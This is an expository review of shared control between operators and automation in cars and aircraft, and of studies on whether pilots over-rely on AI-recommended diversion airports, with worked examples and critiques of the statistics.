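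A system can combine the operator's and the machine's inputs in two basic ways. In blending, a computer takes the command the operator has given and mixes it with the machine's. In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the machine pushes on the wheel or stick itself. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, call blending "indirect" and haptic control "direct". Both differ from traded control, in which only one party steers at any moment.

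### Blending

The usual formula for blending is a weighted average:

u = a × u_machine + (1 − a) × u_human

The result, u, is the command that reaches the vehicle. The weight a is the machine's authority, which runs from 0 (the operator alone) to 1 (the machine alone).

Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees left to change lanes, while the machine has detected a car in the blind spot and commands 2 degrees right. Counting left as positive, an authority of 0.25 gives

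u = 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 10 = 7

so the car steers 7 degrees left. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the driver feels no resistance. The only sign of disagreement is that the car turns less sharply than usual, which could also be due to wind or a soft tyre.

If the software raises its authority to 0.75, the same hand position steers the car only 1 degree left. A driver who does not know the reason may turn the wheel further, and would have to turn it to 34 degrees to steer the car 7 degrees left again. If the authority then drops to 0.25 while the wheel is still at 34 degrees, the car steers 25 degrees left. A real driver would correct along the way, but the example shows how a hidden change of authority can make a sensible response dangerous.

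Blending can also hide how little control remains. In 1992 El Al Flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter, lost both engines on its right wing soon after leaving Amsterdam. Rijndorp (2016), in *Aviate, Navigate*, notes that the pilots had to turn the control wheel by up to 60 of its 80 degrees just to fly straight. This was hard work, but the position of the wheel showed them how little control was left. A flight computer that made the correction itself would let pilots hold the wheel near its centre and so remove that clue. Rijndorp therefore added the damaged aircraft's remaining limits to the pilots' displays, to show where it could still fly. A simulator experiment suggested that this may help pilots plan and may reduce their workload.

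### Haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the machine behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its own target:

torque = k × (machine's target angle − actual wheel angle)

The stiffness, k, sets how hard the machine pushes on the wheel. In the same lane change, suppose k is 0.2 newton-metres per degree. If the driver holds the wheel firmly at 10 degrees left, the gap is 12 degrees and the machine pushes to the right with 2.4 newton-metres. The car still follows the driver's full 10 degrees, because the wheel's position controls the steering.

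In practice the driver's arms give way a little. If they act like a second spring with a stiffness of 0.6, the wheel settles at 7 degrees left, where both sides push with 1.8 newton-metres. At the rim of a typical steering wheel, that is about the weight of a litre of water. The car follows the same path as it did under blending, because the balance point of two springs is also a weighted average. The machine's authority is its share of the total stiffness:

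a = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

This time, however, the driver can feel that the machine disagrees, in which direction and roughly how strongly, but can't feel that there is a car in the blind spot. The driver can change the outcome by tensing their arms. If their arms become three times as stiff, the machine's share falls to 0.1 and the wheel moves to 8.8 degrees left.

### Who sets the authority

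In the simplest systems, the designers fix how much authority the machine has. In others, software changes it during the journey. Wang and colleagues describe designs based on risk, which leave the driver alone in safe situations, give the machine control in dangerous ones and mix the two in between. At the extreme, some fighter aircraft take over completely for a few seconds to avoid hitting the ground. Other designs respond to the driver's state, such as drowsiness or distraction. Some of these assume that drivers need the most help when they have too much to do, or so little that their attention drifts. The system in *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which teaches advanced driving, reduces its assistance in steps until the learner feels only the normal forces from the road.

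The machine's authority can also depend on how uncertain it is. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set this authority to 1 minus the probability that the machine will fail. Their robot had to put a peg in a hole without knowing the hole's exact position, so authority shifted towards the operator as the peg approached the hole. The spring in the operator's hand controller also softened, within a range of 10 to 75 newtons per metre, so that the operator could feel the machine's confidence fall.

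The force an operator feels is ambiguous because it depends on both the spring's stiffness, which reflects the machine's confidence, and the distance between the hand and the machine's target. A spring of 75 newtons per metre pushes with 1.5 newtons when the hand is 2 centimetres from the target, and so does a spring of 50 newtons per metre at 3 centimetres. To tell high confidence and a small disagreement from lower confidence and a larger one, the operator would have to move the controller and feel how the force changes. Owan and colleagues found that their system tolerated errors in the hole's position more than five times as large as a robot working alone could, but that comparison does not show whether people understood that a softer spring meant lower confidence.

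They also found that authority could flip rapidly back and forth when the person and the robot disagreed strongly near the hole. Smoothing the changes over about 0.08 seconds stopped this and prevents jerks, but the operator does not learn from it why authority is changing.

A change in control surprises people when they cannot see what caused it. For example, a driver may look over one shoulder before changing lanes, and a camera may classify this as distraction and stiffen the steering. The car then responds differently to a familiar movement of the wheel. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, warns that a system that suddenly takes control because it infers that the pilot is overloaded may startle the pilot, who may then rely on it less. Midwood recommends modes that look clearly different, and changes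 that are gradual, predictable and reversible where time allows. These are proposals for future experiments to test.

Airline pilots already face a form of this problem. In modern Airbus aircraft, computers keep the pilot from exceeding the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the pilot's sidestick gives no sign of this, because the pilot's input and the computers' corrections are combined inside the computers. After some failures, the computers drop part of the protection. Pulling the stick fully back can then stall the aircraft, meaning that the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

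In 2009 the crew of Air France 447 lost some of these protections after a sensor failure. They wrongly believed they were flying too fast, and pulled back into a stall. In 2014 a fault and the crew's response led to a similar loss of protection on AirAsia 8501. The pilots took nine seconds to make a correcting input, by which time the aircraft had banked to 54 degrees. Van Baelen and colleagues argue that forces on the stick could help prevent such accidents. But both crashes had several causes, so we cannot conclude from them that a different stick would have saved the aircraft.

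### What a reason contains and how to deliver it

A full explanation of an intervention covers the machine's goal, the threat it has detected, the limit it is protecting, who has authority and what will happen next. For an aircraft close to a stall, this could be: "Keeping flying speed. Wind shear ahead. Angle limit reached. Computer is limiting your stick. Nose will stay down until speed recovers." No pilot has time to listen to all this in an emergency. Midwood suggests that under time pressure, a recommendation with its rationale, plus the system's confidence and next action, may be more useful than a full explanation.

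| Channel | Speed | What it conveys well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Arm reflexes begin in about a tenth of a second | Direction and strength of the correction | Gives no cause |
| Vibration | A fraction of a second | That a limit is near, and sometimes which way to move | Many limits can feel the same |
| Lights | Fast if they are in view | Who has authority | Need a code that people must learn |
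| Graphics | One or more glances | Which limit is close, how close, and where the threat is | Useless while the operator looks elsewhere |
| Speech | Two or three words a second | Any part of the reason | Slow, and other sounds can mask it |

Saying "Car on your left, steering right" takes more than two seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels over 55 metres. Speech is therefore better for announcing a manoeuvre in advance or explaining it afterwards, while force can guide the hands during it. A graphic can show the reason while the force is applied, if the operator is already looking at the display.

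### Better control without better understanding

Most experiments on shared control measure how well people steer or fly. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) studies when an autopilot should hand over to the pilot after a severe failure, and counts this as a kind of shared control although only one party flies at a time. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, watched an autopilot in a desktop simulator keep the aircraft's nose on a moving target. The aircraft suddenly became slow to respond, and a sound signalled the participants to take over with a joystick immediately, after 1.1 seconds or after 5.5 seconds.

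The 1.1-second delay came from a model that tracks how far the aircraft's control surfaces can still move before reaching their limits. With this timing, the average tracking error was 348, compared with 354 for an immediate alert, 383 for the late alert and 478 for the autopilot alone. The first two figures are too close to show which timing was better. The handover was also smoother with the 1.1-second delay, as tracking error rose by 26 between the ten seconds before the failure and the ten seconds after it, compared with 82 for the immediate alert and 216 for the late one. But the late alert left the failing autopilot in control for more than six of those ten seconds, so much of the 216 may be the autopilot's error. In a test of a milder failure with only three people, the handover was about equally smooth with all three timings.

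These results show that people can do better than a struggling autopilot if they take over in time. They reveal little about explanation, because the sound did not indicate what had failed and the participants had learned beforehand what to do when they heard it.

Driving studies have found similar gains. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and in 21.2% when steering alone.

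In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both performance and how well drivers felt they understood the car. They put 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, in a virtual-reality simulator with a steering wheel that could push back. On each run, the car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. Every automated run included a failure in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Each driver did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in which a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control. The automation began to take control back one second after the driver stopped pushing.

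Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner with haptic control than with traded control, and their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations weaker. Their minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was also 0.35 standard deviations longer. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how reactions were measured. Under traded control, a reaction began when control passed to the driver. Under haptic control, it began when the driver's torque opposed the machine's, which can happen simply because the driver is holding the wheel firmly. This problem does not affect the time to collision. As in other experiments with planted errors, the drivers were probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary road.

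After each run the drivers rated the car from 1 to 10 on several statements. The more their torque had opposed the machine's, the less they felt that the car had understood them. But this conflict had no detectable link to how well they felt they understood the car. The car had no understanding of them, since it followed a recorded path and did not adapt. George and colleagues conclude that carefully tuning the forces may be enough to make people feel understood. That could make a car more pleasant to drive, but it could also mislead drivers about what the car can do.

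The drivers' sense of control was also a poor guide to safety, as they tended to report more control on runs where they had reacted later. Some wrote that gentle forces helped them recognise what the car was about to do, while strong forces, unnecessary jerks and badly timed manoeuvres made the car harder to understand. The problem may therefore lie in particular moments that an average over a whole run does not capture.

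### Feeling the limits of flight

Van Baelen and colleagues report three attempts to let pilots feel the flight envelope through the sidestick. In the first, the stick gave a single tick when the aircraft left the safe part of the envelope, became stiffer as it went further, and shook when it was close to a stall. In some situations the stick's resting position also moved towards the correction the pilot needed to make. Eleven Airbus pilots flew through wind shear (a sudden change of wind) and icing in a simulator, with and without these cues. The pilots said the cues made them more aware of the situation, but their performance, safety margins and workload did not change significantly.

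The second design used only vibrations, with pulses shaped to indicate a direction. When 24 private pilots flew through wind shear, they lost an average of 286 metres of altitude with the vibrations and 294 without them, which was not a significant difference. The group that started with the vibrations seemed to learn faster, but the statistical tests did not confirm this.

The third design used force alone, making the stick stiffer and moving it towards the correct position. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* compares three groups of private pilots, 36 in total, who received force, vibrations or neither. Van Baelen and colleagues report that the force group lost an average of 316 metres on the first run, against 400 with vibrations and 394 with no cues. The force group also exceeded the stall limit by significantly less than the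 vibration group. Its advantage over the group without cues was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), so the evidence that force makes a first encounter safer than no cue is weaker than the averages suggest.

After four runs, the researchers switched the force off. Performance immediately got worse, and pilots said they were missing information. By then, the pilots who had never had any cues had reached a similar level of safety through practice. Van Baelen and colleagues therefore recommend vibrations for training, and force for normal operation as long as it is always available. This condition is hard to meet because a failure that removes the envelope protection could also remove the force.

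They also argue that the force must have improved pilots' awareness because it helped from the first run, but this doesn't follow. A pilot can yield to a push on the stick without knowing the reason for it, and the pilots' own ratings of their awareness did not change significantly. The pilots flew worse without the force, which suggests that they had learned to follow the stick more than to judge the limits themselves.

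### Does force explain anything?

Critics object that force cues show people what to do but not why. An early test by Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) supports this: participants could tell from the stick which of their actions the protection was limiting, but could not consistently identify what had changed in the aircraft's condition. In the systems that Van Baelen and colleagues built, for example, the stick can resist a pull because the aircraft is flying too slowly or because the manoeuvre is putting too much load on the wings. Easing the pull helps in both cases, but the aircraft needs more speed only in the first, so a pilot who follows the force correctly may still plan the next step badly.

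One view is that making the correct movement in the first second matters more than knowing the reason for it, which can come through another channel. de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback Through the Visual Display of Flight Envelope Boundaries*, tested a way to show the reason with 15 Airbus pilots and a simulator instructor. In earlier research, pilots had been unsure what triggered the forces on the stick. The new display put yellow and red limits beside the readings for speed, bank, load and wing angle, with a bar that thickened as the stick became stiffer, so a pilot who felt resistance could see which limit caused it. Each participant flew 12 approaches with the forces on, six with the normal display and six with the new one.

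With the new display, 11 of the 16 pilots felt less short of essential information during wind shear, and 12 preferred it overall. The pilots also rated their understanding of the forces slightly higher, though the experiment did not test whether they could predict what the stick would do. With the normal display, many had felt ticks in the stick that they could not explain. The new display reduced the time they spent beyond the bank and speed margins during the approach, but it made no significant difference to workload or to the altitude they lost in wind shear.

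Two pilots also stalled and crashed in wind shear while using the new display. One said he had followed its wing-angle indication instead of the standard procedure. De Rooij and colleagues repeated these flights and left the crashes out of the main results. Two crashes are too few to show that the display was at fault, but leaving them out removes the worst outcomes from the comparison of altitude loss. The crashes also raise the possibility that a pilot who can see the reason for a force will treat the display as an instruction.

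Visual cues can have the same weakness as force if they show only the next action. Esmek, Tauro-Padival and colleagues, in *Trajectory-Based Obstacle Avoidance and Pilot Cueing via 3D Conformal Symbology*, are developing cues for helicopters flying low in poor visibility. Earlier research had used a sideways push on the pilot's stick to steer around obstacles. They replaced the push with symbols on a head-up display that show how far to bank, how fast to climb and when to slow down. The display also outlines a no-go zone up to 30 feet above each obstacle, which gives the pilot a reason for the manoeuvre. In informal interviews, pilots said the first version left almost no time to react, so the researchers changed the guidance to preview the intended path.

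Tests of the new guidance have so far used only mathematical models of pilots. In one simulation, the system first instructed the pilot model to climb over a 600-foot obstacle. The helicopter did not climb fast enough, so after about 38 seconds the system switched to a turn. A pilot model follows such a change without hesitation, but a human pilot halfway through a climb might distrust the new instruction. Friesen and colleagues showed helicopter pilots a line marking the steepest climb the aircraft could manage. A line like that could let pilots see the reason for the switch before it happened.

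## Do pilots over-rely on a recommended diversion airport?

An airline crew that has to divert (land somewhere other than the planned destination) usually has minutes to check a recommendation, while a helicopter pilot halfway through a climb has seconds to judge a new instruction. The airline crew should therefore find it easier to catch a bad recommendation. Many airlines also train pilots to make these decisions in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The hyphen marks a pause to think before deciding. A system that recommends an airport starts at the decision, so the crew must either go back through the earlier steps or skip them.

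### NASA's landing planner

NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner to help the crew of a damaged aircraft choose a route and a runway. The planner estimates the risk of the flight to each airport, the approach and the landing, and ranks the options by combined risk. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an early simulator test in which pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with the planner when the weather was very poor. Many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind. Those who chose a longer but worse runway tended to crash.

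Ho and colleagues then studied whether explanations would make pilots trust the planner more. They showed 12 airline pilots six diversions near Denver on slides, without a flight simulator. In two diversions, pilots saw only basic information such as the weather, runway and airport facilities. In two others, they also saw the planner's estimate of success, for example a 34% chance of landing at the first attempt. In the remaining two, they saw the estimate and the reasons for it, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. The pilots ranked the airports, which the slides listed in random order.

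Trust was lowest with the basic information and highest with the reasons, and the difference between these two versions was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons.

In three of the six diversions, the pilots had relevant information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger was ill, but the planner had no data about passengers, so its ranking did not account for medical care and its top-ranked airport was not the best choice. These three diversions can show whether explanations lead pilots to follow poor advice. The table gives the average correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

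| | Basic information | Success estimate | Estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had all the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The basic version did not include the planner's opinion, so the first column shows how far pilots agreed with the planner by their own judgement. When the planner lacked a fact, agreement should have stayed low, but it doubled once pilots saw the reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing. In the same three diversions, the correlation between pilots' rankings and a consensus ranking combined from all the pilots fell from 0.72 with basic information to 0.48 with reasons, so pilots who read the reasons agreed less with their colleagues. However, each figure is based on only about a dozen rankings, and the change in agreement with the planner was not statistically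 significant.

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2016 with a later version of the planner. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers, each diverting six aircraft at a time under time pressure. It is unclear from the two reports whether anyone took part in both experiments, but at least one of the later pilots was new, because that pilot had at most 5,000 flight hours and everyone in the first experiment had more.

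Trust rose with explanation again, and this time the researchers also recorded what the pilots checked. With basic information, pilots looked at the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation in 62% to 65% of cases. When they could see the success estimate, with or without reasons, this fell to 28% to 44%. When the aircraft had a low-risk option, they looked at other airports in 74% of cases with basic information but only 37% or 38% with the estimate. Adding written reasons to the estimate made little further difference.

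The paper's abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often as they were given more explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Even a clear rise would not have shown that pilots were relying on the planner appropriately, because by the planner's own calculations no airport was ever better than the one it recommended. The drop in checking is also hard to judge, because it saved time when the recommendations were sound but could have led pilots to miss an error if there had been one.

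When the planner rated its own recommendation as risky, pilots kept looking for alternatives in 76% to 78% of cases. This is a sensible response, but the warning depends on the planner having information about the danger. Without that information, the planner may report a low risk, which is when pilots check least.

### An airport that was filling up

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of omission more directly. Their 32 pilots, 30 first officers and two captains, came from four German airlines. They had a median of 2,500 flight hours and 1.5 career diversions. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with the diversion app on a tablet beside it, and thought aloud while choosing an airport. They did not have to fly there.

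All versions of the app showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with runway, weather and fuel data. Eight pilots had no further help. Another eight received recommendations once the emergency began. For them, the app ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best. It also coloured values yellow if they barely met a criterion, such as a minimum amount of fuel, and red if they failed it. A third group had continuous hints: they saw the coloured table throughout the flight but never a ranking. The last group had these hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

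The ranking came from a formula that gives each airport points on each criterion, multiplies them by weights and adds them up. An airport loses more points for falling short of a requirement than it gains for exceeding it by the same amount. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and an airport gains 1 point for each unit better than required and loses 3 for each unit worse. An airport with 4 units of spare runway but 2 units too much crosswind scores 4 − 6 = −2. One that exceeds both requirements by half a unit scores 1 and ranks higher. With many criteria, a pilot can't easily see why one airport ranks above another, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula is comparable in this respect to an opaque neural network.

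Every pilot faced three emergencies in the same order. The first was an engine failure after leaving Geneva for London. The app recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The second was a suspected heart attack between Tenerife and Munich, and the app recommended Casablanca. Four other pilots had told the researchers beforehand that they would rather go to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro. The eight pilots who saw only recommendations agreed with the app in all 16 of their decisions in these two emergencies. The eight without AI chose the same airports in 14 of 16, so the agreement does not show that the recommendations influenced anyone.

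In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The app recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good transport links to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also be diverting there, and the app had no traffic data. Zhang and colleagues based the scenario on a real flight, in which Hanover had filled up. They had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to consider whatever they would in a real flight. If pilots said they would ask about traffic, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of room. Those who still chose Hanover had therefore not considered traffic.

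| Version of the app | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

### How strong is the evidence?

Zhang and colleagues compared the pilots who had recommendations with those who had no AI, using a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Seven of these 16 pilots chose Hanover. The test asks how often chance alone would put at least six of the seven in the recommendation group. There are 11,440 ways to pick seven pilots out of 16. In 224 of them (28 × 8), six come from the recommendation group and one from the other, and in another 8 all seven come from the recommendation group. The probability is therefore

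(224 + 8) ÷ 11,440 = 232 ÷ 11,440 ≈ 0.02

The one-sided p-value of 0.02 is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the difference is statistically significant. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large differences in the other direction, gives 0.04. But the result is fragile, because the one-sided p-value would have been 0.06 if one fewer pilot with recommendations had chosen Hanover. The researchers also compared the other two versions with no AI, so they made three comparisons. The simplest correction for this, multiplying the one-sided p-value by three, raises it to 0.06.

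The size of the effect is even less certain. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots without AI (75% against 12.5%), but the 95% confidence interval for this relative risk runs from 0.92 to 39. Statisticians calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error that depends on the four counts:

√(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.957

The logarithm of 6 is 1.79. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.957 gives −0.085 and 3.67, which convert back to 0.92 and 39. The interval is wide mainly because of the term 1/1, which comes from the single pilot without AI who chose Hanover. If two had chosen it, the relative risk would have been 3 instead of 6. The interval just includes 1, the value for no effect, although the Fisher test was significant. The two methods can disagree because the interval is two-sided and relies on an approximation that works poorly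 with such small counts.

The choice of Hanover is also an imperfect measure of whether pilots considered traffic. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations did not mention traffic as a reason, compared with three of the eight without AI. This difference is not significant on the same one-sided test (p = 0.16).

Still, the difference is large and in the direction the researchers predicted, and the pilots' spoken reasoning fits it. Recommendations probably made some pilots overlook traffic, but an experiment with 16 pilots and one planted omission can't show how often this would happen across real diversions. In a real flight, the crew would probably have discovered the error when they contacted air traffic control. They would then have lost time and fuel, with more serious consequences only if they had left themselves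 too little of either.

There is much less evidence that hints are safer than recommendations. Four of eight pilots chose Hanover with hints alone, compared with six of eight with recommendations alone. A one-sided Fisher test on these counts gives p = 0.30, and comparing recommendations alone with the combined version gives p = 0.16. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, nevertheless write that continuous hints led to less overreliance. The differences are in that direction, but they could easily have arisen by chance.

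### Working forwards and backwards

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which pilots reason. In forward reasoning, pilots start with the facts, work out their options and then choose. In backward reasoning, they start with the recommended airport and look for problems with it. Pilots who reason backward tend to check the facts on the screen, such as Hanover's runway length and weather. Both were acceptable, and nothing in the table would have led them to ask where the other Hamburg flights were going.

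The think-aloud records offer some support. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations considered the airports at the top of the app's list, while six of the eight with hints came up with options of their own. In the medical emergency, five pilots with hints used a plan they had made earlier in the flight. Six of the eight with the combined version took the recommendation as confirming a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight with recommendations alone.

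In the Hamburg case, two of the three pilots who had set the recommendations aside thought of traffic, while none of the five who considered the recommended airports did. The researchers suggest that independent thinking helped pilots see beyond the system's limits. These pilots may also have been more careful to begin with, and would have thought of traffic with any version of the app.

The hints did not always lead to forward reasoning. Pilots took several minutes to handle the engine failure, and the aircraft flew so far in that time that they had to reassess their options. For the Hamburg flight, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when they instead needed an airport that suited the passengers and the airline.

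The hints could also mislead pilots. The colours steered them away from Berlin, a good airport, without recommending another. The app marked Berlin's runway in red because it was slightly wet. Pilots without AI either dismissed this in a few words or said nothing about it. Many of those with coloured tables found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the runway was safe. One explained why he had looked at Hanover instead: "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

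This complicates the main result, because the version with recommendations also used red and yellow. Compared with the plain table, it added a ranking, a mark on the best airports and a warning against Berlin. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the preference for Hanover came from the recommendation rather than the colours. A fifth group with a ranking but no colours would have helped to separate the two effects.

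### Recommendations did not save time over hints

Decision time ran from when pilots opened the app, or switched it to emergency mode, until they named an airport. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided on average 85 seconds faster than those without AI, pilots with hints 99 seconds faster, and pilots with both 119 seconds faster. The differences between the three AI versions were not significant.

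In the medical emergency, pilots without AI were about as fast as those with only recommendations or only hints. Most pilots simply checked the nearest suitable airport, which they could do quickly from a plain table. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. After Hamburg closed, pilots were under no time pressure, and the four groups did not differ significantly.

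Zhang and colleagues had expected pilots to decide faster with recommendations than with hints. They suggest that pilots spent the time they saved on checking a recommendation they had not prepared for. When pilots had already picked Casablanca as an emergency destination, the recommendation confirmed their plan and they could decide at once.

The evidence for this extra speed is weak. The 82-second difference has a p-value of 0.073, which the paper counts as significant because it uses a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The measured times also exclude the time pilots spent studying the hints before the emergency. Excluding it is reasonable if pilots would be watching nearby airports anyway, as they are trained to do, but on a busy flight they might have less attention for the table.

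### What pilots wanted to know

Seventeen of the 32 pilots in this experiment wanted to know exactly what the app's figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping distance allowed for the technical failure. Only three asked why the app recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria, although most research on explaining AI is about how to show people why a model reached its result.

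If the fuel figure leaves out the reserve, a pilot who assumes it is included may think the aircraft can reach an airport that is too far away. Feature weights would not show whether the figure includes the reserve. They also would not have exposed the problem with Hanover, because traffic was not an input and would have had no weight. A short list of what the system leaves out might have helped more, although the pilots had heard a general warning of this kind and many still overlooked traffic.

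Pilots could also edit the criteria to see how the recommendations changed. Some did this when their preferred airport was missing from the list. One pilot could not get the app to recommend the airport he wanted, and then reconsidered his choice. He would not have had that chance if the app had only let him accept or reject its recommendations.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit was seeing so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Airlines might therefore gain much of the value of such an app from a well-designed table without any ranking.

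### The German Aerospace Center's studies

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing a similar assistant, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) tested a version for normal flight. This version warns of problems ahead, suggests responses and lists nearby airports. Eighteen Airbus pilots each flew two scenarios in a simulator with flat screens in place of cockpit panels. In one, the crosswind at Munich rose above the airline's limit, and in the other, snow threatened to close both runways there.

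Half the pilots could open extra pages that showed the source of each message, the system's confidence and details of each airport. On a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, these pilots averaged 3.37 after the first flight and 3.43 after the second. The pilots without the extra pages averaged 3.24 and 3.26. These differences were not significant, and neither were the differences on two other trust questionnaires.

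The groups differed significantly on only one question about trust, whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second flight, the average answer was 3.78 with the extra pages and 2.67 without. Pilots answered about 40 items on trust twice, so a single significant difference could be due to chance. Several pilots also forgot they could open the page explaining a message. Two of them began to use it in the second flight after a reminder, which may be why their answers changed.

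In interviews, pilots said that the explanations did help them trust the system, and they valued knowing the data source most. They were unsure how to use the confidence level because they would need long experience to judge its accuracy. Some pilots without the extra pages asked where the weather information came from. As in the Hanover experiment, pilots wanted to know about the data more than the algorithm.

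Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, compares two versions of the system and concludes that more transparency does not necessarily raise trust but helps pilots judge whether their trust is appropriate. In the 2024 experiment, at least, this conclusion rests on the pilots' own opinions. Ternus wrote the system's messages by hand and did not test whether pilots would notice a wrong one, so the study does not show that the explanations improved reliance.

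DLR's other recent studies have also focused on whether pilots find such tools useful. In *DLR Project NICo*, Gonzalez Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) had seven two-pilot crews use an app that ranks airports in a full-motion A320 simulator. This is closer to airline practice than one pilot at a desk, since a second pilot may catch what the first overlooks. The crews liked the app and reported little workload, but the fault they dealt with was not urgent. The published summary also describes no comparison with crews who lacked the app, so it cannot support the researchers' conclusion that the app lowers workload.

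In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed an earlier version to 14 pilots by video call. It ranked airports by five equally weighted factors: stopping distance, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecasts of storm clouds. Thirteen said its filter for the airline's needs was inadequate. They wanted information on maintenance, medical care, ground handling and whether the airport had a second runway in case one closed. Any of these could decide where a crew should go, so real systems are likely to have gaps like the missing traffic data at Hanover.

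None of these later studies repeats the Hanover test or contradicts its result. In autumn 2025, DLR ran another simulator study, with 21 commercial pilots, on how much information pilots need about an AI assistant to trust it.

### Recommendations or hints?

The best argument for recommendations is that pilots also make mistakes without them. In the early NASA test, some pilots crashed because they preferred a long runway to a safer short one. A ranking can draw attention to the better option in a way that a plain table may not. Four of the pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues said that AI could suggest good but unfamiliar airports and would not overlook things under pressure.

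The Hanover experiment could not measure this benefit. In its first two emergencies, almost everyone without AI already chose the recommended airport, so the recommendation could improve few decisions, and in the third it could only make decisions worse. The experiment therefore tested for overreliance, but it included no emergency where pilots would usually choose badly on their own and the system would be right.

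The value of recommendations depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose that the system lacks a decisive fact in 5 of every 100 diversions, and that recommendations raise the share of poor choices in those cases from 12.5% to 75%, as in the experiment. This adds about three poor choices per 100 diversions. The system does more good than harm if it prevents more than three equally serious mistakes in the other 95. A crowded airport is usually a smaller problem than a crash, so preventing one crash could outweigh many poor choices like Hanover. No study has measured these rates in airline service.

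A system's design also affects whether it can catch pilots' mistakes. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares learning methods that model pilots' choices, using 7,140 examples expanded from survey answers. Pilots may find such a system's recommendations easy to accept. But if most pilots in the survey preferred long runways too strongly, the system would learn the same preference and could not correct it.

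The number of options an assistant offers may also affect how much pilots rely on it. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues asked six airline pilots to try three mock-ups of a rerouting assistant. When it proposed one route, pilots decided quickly and may have accepted the route even if it was not the best for them. When it proposed two or three, they took longer and compared them. Pilots preferred the version with three. However, the assistant offered a single route only for minor threats, so pilots may have decided quickly partly because the problems were easier.

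Pilots accept hints more readily than recommendations. All the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted the coloured highlights in principle, although seven stressed that the warnings had to make sense. Seventeen found recommendations useful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some who objected felt that recommendations took the decision away from them. Others did not share this concern, because they saw questioning the system as part of a pilot's job.

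Hints also leave more work to the pilot, which is a drawback when the pilot has no good idea to start from. Zhang and Reicherts describe an investment experiment in which one AI tool recommended funds and another commented on the participant's own plan. Participants using the second tool built slightly more diversified portfolios with fewer trades. But participants found the recommendations easier to act on and a better source of new ideas, and they were evenly split on which tool they preferred.

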